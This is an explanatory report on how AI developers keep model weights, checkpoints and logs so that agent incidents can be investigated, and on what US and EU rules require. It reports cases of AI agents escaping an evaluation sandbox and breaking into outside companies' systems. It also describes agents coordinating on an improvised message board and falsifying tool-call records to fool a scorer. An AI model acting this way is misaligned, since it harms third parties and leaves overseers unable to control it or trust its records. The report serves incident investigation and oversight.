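There is still little reason to keep every checkpoint. The important ones are those that served users, ran agents doing real work inside the company, or were tested by an evaluator. The tested ones are easy to overlook, but AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and if the earlier one disappeared, nobody could investigate why their scores differed. For the rest, the developer can keep a lineage record and a digest, which will identify the checkpoint if a copy turns up later.

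### Retirement and preservation policies

Customers lose access to a hosted model when the provider retires it. Anthropic says each of its model IDs has its own deprecation and retirement schedule, and it has generally promised at least 60 days' notice. A customer who has pinned a snapshot for an important agent should use that time to rerun the main tests and save the answers, since this may be the last chance to collect any from that build.

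A developer can keep a model's weights after retiring it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and concern that a model might behave badly to avoid being shut down. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 repeats the commitment, with exceptions for extreme cases such as a legal requirement, and says Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

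This is a strong promise, but Anthropic did not design it for incident investigations. It covers weights, not the serving software used on a particular day or the records that link a request ID to a deployment. It also applies only to models that are released or in significant internal use, and a checkpoint that Anthropic gave only to evaluators might not count as either.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians, but this was an informal remark about one model. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in 2024, so anyone can keep a copy. Publication protects a model against the loss of its developer, but it can't be undone, and the published build may differ from the one customers used.

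### Stored, runnable and accessible

A build may be stored, runnable or accessible, and each takes more work than the one before. A build that is only stored has its weights on a disk, but people may not be able to use them.

| Condition | What someone has to maintain | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | All files of the build, in at least two places, with their digests | Confirm which build it is and inspect the weights |
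| Runnable | The serving software, its configuration and suitable hardware | Send it new prompts, with the developer's help |
| Accessible | A working service and permission to use it | Send it new prompts without the developer's involvement |

Stored files can decay, so the keeper should recompute the digests from time to time and replace any damaged copy. Less obviously, software can become unusable even when its files are intact, because the software it depends on changes. Li and colleagues wanted to compare language models with older Datalog tools, including two published in 2020 and 2021, but had to patch the source code in two places before the tools would build with current software. A language model depends on much more, including GPU drivers and kernels for a particular type of processor.

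The simplest precaution is to store the weights together with the inference server's container image, its configuration file, and a set of test prompts with the answers they produced. Someone who restores the build years later can then check it by rerunning the prompts. The answers should match exactly in deterministic mode on the same hardware. On newer hardware they will not, so the checker has to compare many answers statistically, for example with a two-sample test.

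Keeping a build accessible costs the most, since the provider has to reserve servers for a model that few people use. Anthropic said in 2025 that the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat application, and through the API on request. For most investigations, it would be enough if the provider could restart an old build within a few days and let an outside investigator send it prompts, so a provider need not keep every model available.

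Providers need to preserve their records as carefully as the weights. The checklist in *Silent Updates* (2026) includes two useful questions for hosts: do they offer fixed deployment identifiers or deployments identified by a hash of their content, and do they preserve their deployment history where customers can consult it? If a provider keeps every build but deletes the table showing which one answered each request, an investigator can run them all and still not know which one produced the behaviour.

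### The risk of theft

The main objection to preserving weights is that somebody may steal them. Each copy is another target, and a thief could run the model without the provider's safety classifiers or monitoring. This danger continues after the model is retired, because a model that can plan a cyberattack this year will still be able to do so in five years, although defences may have improved by then. Some checkpoints are more dangerous than the released model because the developer saved them before safety training.

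These are good reasons to store fewer builds and to protect them well, but deleting a retired build removes only a small part of the risk. While the model was in service, its weights were in the memory of many servers that handled requests from the internet. An encrypted copy on disks with no network connection is much harder to reach. The developer can split the decryption key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. One dishonest employee then cannot open the archive alone, and the developer can still open it if two shares are lost.

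Encryption makes routine checks slightly harder because the encrypted file has a different digest from the original build. The developer should record both digests. The archive's keeper can then check the encrypted copy for damage without being able to read the weights, and an investigator can check the decrypted build against the original digest after the key holders have unlocked it.

If a checkpoint never left the laboratory and no evaluator tested it, the risk of theft may well outweigh the small chance that anyone will need it. But deleting a build that acted in the outside world destroys evidence that the developer's critics may need as much as the developer does. A developer who deletes such a build should at least keep its manifest and a signed note of who deleted it, when and why.

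## How build records are used to investigate an incident

Suppose a company discovers that somebody has deleted its table of orders. The database log shows the command, the time (14:03:22 UTC) and the account that issued it. Three of the company's agents share that account, so the log doesn't show which of them acted or which model it was running. An investigator has to match the log entry to a run and the run to a build, then find everywhere else that build is in use and every model made from it.

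| Step | Records needed | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Link the act to a run | Tool calls with times, and logs from the damaged system | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or whether an agent acted at all |
| Link the run to a build | Served model identifier for each request, and the provider's record of which build each deployment ran | Investigators may blame the wrong model |
| Find the build's other deployments and its descendants | Deployment list and lineage records | Copies keep running under other names |
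| Stop them | An owner for each deployment, and copies of the evidence | The shutdown may miss a server or erase evidence |
| Rerun the build in similar conditions | The weights, serving software, settings, full prompt and tool results | Nobody can tell whether the act was a rare accident or what would have prevented it |
| Compare it with earlier builds | Preserved checkpoints, and a log of what changed between them | Nobody can tell when the behaviour arose |

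If the company runs its own models and keeps good records, the first three steps may take minutes. One agent's log contains the delete command, timestamped one second before the database carried it out. Investigators trace that entry to a model call, and the server's record shows that build 5ae7b310 answered it. The deployment list shows that a payroll agent also uses this build, and the lineage record lists a quantised copy on another server. If the log contained only a model name, the company would have to stop every agent that used the name, and it could still miss the quantised copy.

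If the agent is still active, the company should stop it before consulting the build records, even if that means stopping some harmless agents too. It can then use the records to decide which agents can restart. Someone should copy a compromised machine's logs and disks before engineers wipe it.

An investigation can also begin with the records, before anyone has reported damage. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed stored transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The two organisations it reached had not noticed. Anthropic says in a later assessment that this first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set containing a fourth incident. It found that incident, which dated from January, in August. A company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would not have found it. Anthropic then searched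 about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### What investigators need from the developer

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest list of what an investigator needs. It divides the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training, the system prompt and the scaffold; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent came across; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly or carries out a plan badly. One incident can have causes of all three kinds. If a malicious email tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the email is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter is a system factor, and the agent's failure to distinguish the email's instructions from its user's is a cognitive error.

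To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the temperature and random seed. Investigators need the version to reconstruct an incident, and can also use it to group incidents caused by the same system. Public incident databases draw mostly on news articles and voluntary submissions, and lack this kind of detail.

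Full logs may contain personal data, so Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep them and share them with investigators on request. They suggest a default retention period, which developers would extend if an investigation began, and longer periods for agents that do risky work such as making purchases. They acknowledge that a thorough investigation may be impossible if a customer has zero data retention, and suggest that providers restrict which customers can have it.

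Two items on their list are easy to forget. The first is a change log for each new model version, covering the training data, feedback, learning methods and any changes to the scaffold. The second is the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. To rerun the deletion of the orders table, for example, investigators need a copy of the database from before the deletion, because an agent that finds an empty database will behave differently.

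### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how long it took to link the intrusion to these agents. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to unusual activity by its agents, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response and had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

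Each company held part of the evidence, and they made the link only when they compared what they had, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI had an earlier chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity inside its network. Staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

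Two models took part in the intrusion. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and only a few of its staff used. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. However, the agents in the evaluation ran it without the safety classifiers and with reduced safeguards, so the name alone could mislead customers into thinking that the service they paid for had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

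A third model acted against OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. A record that said only "Astra family" would have implicated Astra itself, which wasn't involved. Agents running the third model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping the first model would therefore not have been enough, because a different build could use what it had left.

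OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from it. On 29 July it found another checkpoint from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI doesn't explain why the first search missed this checkpoint. A list of running deployments linked to lineage records is meant to catch little-used checkpoints like this one, which a search of the busiest services could easily miss.

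A model can also influence models that share none of its weights, because developers sometimes train one model on text that another has written. The independent review that followed did not cover whether the research model had influenced released models in this way. A change log that names the sources of the training data could show whether it had, but a lineage record that lists only parent weights would not.

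### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, though a small part of the activity could have come from other models.

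Wijk and colleagues could easily have reached conclusions from the wrong evidence. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could identify which agent wrote the message for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for any agent that had used the board. The combined set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

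The transcripts also gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run, and no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times quickly enough, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. They warn that the times in their account may be slightly wrong.

At least 96 of the transcripts, more than 7%, contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, so these transcripts didn't show what had really run. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some known cases. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. All the falsified entries the researchers found were small experiments and easy to recognise. They found no case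 of an agent successfully changing an earlier entry, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification.

A transcript like this can still show which build was running, but it is poor evidence of what the build did. Investigators need a second record from a place the agent can't control, and here Hugging Face had one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. The copy of the message board is less reliable evidence because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but can't be sure. If OpenAI had regularly sent hash-chain values to an outside party, they could have checked. METR has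 since argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read. They therefore used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, analyse and summarise the evidence. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

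OpenAI also set the review's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but its staff say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. These are reasons to treat the review as useful but incomplete, especially since its scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked.

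### The access that METR asks for

On 28 July, just before the first visit, METR published a list of the access outside investigators need after a serious incident. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with the access the team had at OpenAI.

| Access on METR's list | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
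| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Use of a language model to search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, ablations: retraining without part of the data to see whether the behaviour changes | Outside the agreed scope |

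METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a six-day review could not have covered everything on the list. The most important gap was that Wijk and colleagues could not prompt the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident.

### Locking the weights or running them again

OpenAI had good reasons to restrict access to the model. In early July, after agents had taken over an internal service, OpenAI closed the routes they had used and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way out of the environment. A faithful rerun of the incident would again give a persistent model impossible tasks and no safeguards, and any undiscovered flaw in the new environment could lead to a second incident.

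Reading a transcript can't replace running the model, as Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents shows. Anthropic used resampling, in which researchers keep a transcript up to a chosen point, sometimes change one detail, and let the model continue from there many times. In one incident, an internal research model realised that it was attacking a real target and stopped. It had probably stopped by luck, since it backed off in only about 5.5% of the continuations when Anthropic resampled it from the same point. Someone who read only the transcript could have concluded that the model behaves well once it understands the situation.

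Resampling can also show what would have prevented an act. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. When Anthropic resampled the unmodified transcript, the model acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was a real, long-established business barely lowered the rate, to about 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. A developer who had only the transcript might have tried to make real systems look more clearly real, which would have made little difference.

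Most of this work needs no live tools. In the simplest version, the model writes its next action and nobody carries it out. For longer continuations, Anthropic had a second Claude model simulate the tool results. A locked model could therefore run on a machine with no network connection, with investigators on site and the developer's staff controlling the decryption keys. Ezell and colleagues propose similar secure access programmes, either on site or through a special interface. The outputs could still contain working attack methods, so only a few people should see them.

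Supervised resampling has limits because a model that notices its tools are simulated may behave differently. In one of Anthropic's simulated exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, but in every harmful run it described the situation as at least partly fake in its written reasoning. Nobody therefore knows how often it would take such actions in a real system.

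Some events are also too rare to reproduce. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent set up the main message board. If one agent in 10,000 would do that, 300 reruns would have only a

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

chance of showing it even once. By contrast, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. Twenty or thirty reruns from the moment an agent learned of the attack would probably be enough to study why they joined and what would have stopped them.

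OpenAI was therefore right to lock the weights at once, but it would be a mistake to block supervised study of them. Such study is still possible because OpenAI encrypted the model instead of deleting it, and the company says it can re-enable models for particular purposes under strict controls. OpenAI also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys, so investigators would need the original build's digest to confirm that they were running the model involved in the incident.

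### Finding when a behaviour arose

When the model is available, investigators can compare it with earlier builds. Anthropic did this for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it ought to stop. It scored production models going back to Claude 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, and the newest, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged below 2. But Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was worse than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview at about 2.4. If the two were built in much the same way, an investigator would first look at what changed between them.

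Checkpoints from within a single training run can narrow the search further. If a behaviour appears once and then stays, investigators can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. With 500 checkpoints, this takes nine tests. Each test can be small if the behaviour is common. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 acted harmfully in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5, and roughly 15 runs of each build would usually reveal a gap of that size. The developer doesn't need to keep all 500 checkpoints, since even ten evenly spaced ones would narrow the search to about a tenth of the training run. The change log would then show which data or methods the developer introduced in that period.

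The search for the responsible build can fail if the behaviour comes and goes. Anthropic tested Opus 5 at three stages of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 to 1.7. An investigator who tested only the finished model would not have known the behaviour was there earlier.

The result can also depend on the situation that investigators choose to replay. Anthropic replayed moments from three incident transcripts with nine models. Opus 5 declined to take the next harmful step every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never in the internal research model's transcript. If Anthropic had replayed only one of the two, it would have badly misjudged Opus 5. Each model was also continuing a transcript that another model had begun, and might never have reached that point by itself.

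The clearest comparison is between two builds that differ in one known way. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the events at Hugging Face and ran eight of its production models in it. None attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. This variant attacked in 38% of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8 attacked in none. The extra training is therefore a likely cause of the difference. Reward hacking is also a plausible explanation for the behaviour of OpenAI's model, but investigators would need that model and its earlier checkpoints to test this.

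Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and permission for staff to share confidential information. METR's list of publications, whose latest entry is dated 5 November 2026, does not yet include a report from this investigation, though it does include two separate reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. All the detailed findings about Anthropic's models so far come from Anthropic.

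### What acted and why it acted

Anthropic knew which models had acted in its incidents and could run them again, but its first explanation was still wrong. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed its targets were part of a simulation. After the resampling experiments, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty test environment. It searched the training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It also doesn't fully understand why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

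Much less is known about OpenAI's research model. Knowing which model was involved allowed OpenAI to find related models and restrict access to them, but it does not explain why hundreds of agents took instructions from one another and joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. One researcher pointed out to Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could be part of the reason, but testing this was outside the scope of their review.

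## What laws and official guidance require

METR could examine OpenAI's agents because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and invited METR in. Another company might have kept less, and whether that broke a rule would depend on the country, the type of system and the size of the model. Most of the rules cover logs or incident reports in general. Few mention model versions, and no binding rule clearly requires developers to keep the weights.

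### Federal guidance on preserving evidence

The most direct advice on preserving builds comes from three US agencies: NIST, which develops technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which works on civilian cybersecurity. On 16 October 2026 they published ten practices for handling incidents while a company trains or evaluates agents. The title uses "super intelligence", which is now the federal agencies' term for AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices are intended for organisations that work with highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's evaluation in July fits that description. The practices may also apply to companies that only use such agents, but they are voluntary for everyone.

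After an incident, an operator should preserve the model weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments, network logs, and any actions or tool calls that the controls rejected, according to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review. Logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant, and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. Such logs would have made METR's work at OpenAI easier, since the transcripts it received gave no times for individual actions. The agencies set no retention period. Operators should keep the evidence to the extent necessary to investigate, and they decide what that requires.

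The summary doesn't list a model version or digest among the contents of a log, but an operator would need one to follow the recovery advice, which is to rebuild from verified copies of the weights, scaffold code, container images and tool configurations. The operator should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, which requires a stored transcript.

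Another recommendation is to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check them with models from a different family than the one under investigation. METR and Redwood had instead relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself under investigation. Investigators can follow this advice only if they know which models were involved and what those models descend from.

The agencies define "control incidents" as events in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a document, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. Investigators can make this distinction only if they have everything the agent read before it acted. They could not determine from the model's version whether an agent deleted a table on its own initiative or because of a malicious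 email.

### What federal prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum about companies that use AI. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that prosecutors should evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, and of what the AI system did. They may ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

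Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide how to treat the company, and the memorandum supplements their instructions for doing so. It creates no legal obligation and doesn't prescribe how to keep records. But a company that can't say what its agent did may find it harder to show prosecutors that its programme worked. This could affect many companies, because the memorandum defines AI broadly enough to include ordinary business software.

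Poor records would not amount to a crime. Prosecutors may find a company's controls deficient, but under most statutes deficient controls do not necessarily prove the intent that an offence requires. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability either.

The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should test by asking whether it was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A company with confidential data and its own tamper-evident logs should be able to justify the choice. The choice would be much harder to defend if neither the company nor the provider could say what a high-risk agent had done.

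Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. The prompt, the tool calls and any human approvals would show what the agent was told and what it did, even if nobody knew which build had answered. The build matters if the company argues that a change the provider made to the model caused the new price. Prosecutors would want evidence for that claim, and a served model identifier saved with each request would be a good start.

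### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts its own name on it, to keep the logs. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

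None of this applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law of July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, but for most systems it does not list what each entry must contain. The Act also requires providers to state the version of the system and of relevant software in their technical documentation, and to keep that documentation for ten years. An investigator can therefore expect to learn which version of a recruitment product was on sale in a given month, but not necessarily which snapshot ranked a particular applicant.

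These duties also leave out some of the most useful records. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment system on a hosted model and sells it to an employer. The software company, as provider of the high-risk system, and the employer, as deployer, must each keep the logs they control. But only the company that hosts the model knows which deployment of the model handled each request, and Articles 19 and 26 do not require it to keep a record of this. The software company could ask for that record in its contract with the host.

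Article 73 comes closest to a duty to preserve a build. It requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents and report them to national authorities, generally within 15 days. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* notes that the article also forbids providers to alter the evidence. Specifically, a provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would stop a provider from overwriting the faulty version on the day of the incident, but it does not require anyone to have kept the version that ran six months earlier. Although the article is in a different chapter from the logging duties, it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

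### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 covers models rather than finished systems. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of computation). Since August 2025 these providers have had to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The article doesn't specify a log format or retention period.

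The details are in the Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. They also agree to fill in a form about each model and keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market. They enter the model's name on the form and, where available and appropriate, evidence of its authenticity. The form's examples are a secure hash, if the provider distributes the model's files, and a web address, if the model is a hosted service.

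A secure hash is a digest, so the Code comes close to calling for a proper build identifier for open-weight models. A hosted model's web address barely identifies the build behind it, because the provider can put new weights there at any time. The Code is therefore weakest for hosted models, where customers most need help. Nothing prevents a provider from also giving the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a digest of a hosted model's secret weights.

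### Whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable in the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in October 2026 by the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the Act probably required OpenAI to do so, but only on a generous reading.

The first difficulty is the definition of a serious incident. Legislators wrote it for AI systems before they added the rules on models, and it covers only four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. An attack that steals passwords and source code but breaks nothing could plausibly count only as harm to property, and lawyers seem to understand "property" here as physical objects.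 On a literal reading, such an attack is not a serious incident.

The Commission's guidelines fill this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. Their examples include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's weights leave a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch infer from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code also requires signatories to report when a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to such a breach. OpenAI has signed the Code. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, though, so a company could still argue for the literal reading.

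The second difficulty is which models the Act covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* described a gap in the rules, because the reporting duty applies once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never marketed the research model behind most of the attack. Bastians and Herbosch reply that the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The Act covers indirect contributions, so Sol's involvement could trigger the duty. The report would then have to describe every model that played a significant role, including the unreleased research model.

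This argument depends on knowing which models ran. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. If OpenAI's records had described all the agents as "internal evaluation agents", nobody could have established that a released model was among them, and the legal case for a report would have been much weaker. The argument also depends on when Sol was released, because some of the agents' earlier activity took place before then.

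Bastians and Herbosch worry more about the next case, because a provider could argue that the Act doesn't apply to an attack involving only internal models. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to confirm that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, to clarify whether near misses do, and perhaps to protect companies that report from sanctions, as aviation regulators do.

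### What American state laws leave out

Three American states have laws on the largest AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026), and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, all three apply to developers anywhere whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations and are available to people in the state.

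*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, Lawfare, September 2026) argues that these laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. This is true of California's SB 53. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, an SB 53 report must contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. A developer could complete the report without identifying a build. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

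Two provisions of SB 53 soften this criticism slightly. A developer that removes sensitive information from a document it has to publish must keep the full version for five years, but this covers safety documents, not logs or weights. The second provision could be more useful. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they respond to critical incidents. The state can penalise them for breaking it, by up to $1 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). A developer that promised in its framework to preserve the weights after an incident would have to do so, but developers write their own frameworks and can leave such a promise out.

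New York came closer to requiring build records. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. To repeat a test properly, outsiders would need to know which build the developer tested. The state later amended the law to bring it closer to California's. Even the original record-keeping duty covered tests, not incidents, so it would not have closed LaRoche's gap.

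Unlike the other two, Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Auditors could notice poor record-keeping and recommend improvements, but they could not recover a checkpoint that the developer had already deleted. Illinois also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there may be an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a news report republished by SoylentNews before the governor signed the bill. This leaves little time to work out which build was responsible if the developer did not record it beforehand.

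Many serious incidents would not require a report. In California, three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve harm that has already happened. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and a "catastrophic risk" counts only if it has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard for the developer to judge. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* cites a Lawfare analysis by Arnold and Llerena, which found that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident.

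LawAI adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the main model exceeded California's computing threshold. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so the answer depends on the model's lineage. LawAI proposes avoiding this problem by requiring developers to report incidents involving any of their models. Its proposal would also let the state compel developers to hand over records, let it examine the systems involved, and require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

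California may adopt some of these ideas. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend changes that would cover incidents like the July attack. The recommendations, released on 16 November, include a wider duty to report incidents and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The article mentions no duty to keep logs or weights. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

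In the meantime, states have used their ordinary powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and California's attorney general sued it in November. Companies that expect a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant evidence anyway. These measures can stop a developer from deleting evidence, but they cannot recover a log that expired before anyone discovered the incident.

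### The case for and against a detailed mandate

Incidents can take months to discover, which is a strong reason to require companies to keep records before anything goes wrong. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga gives three examples. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. A six-month minimum retention period like the EU's would have covered these three cases, but not the January incident that Anthropic found in August.

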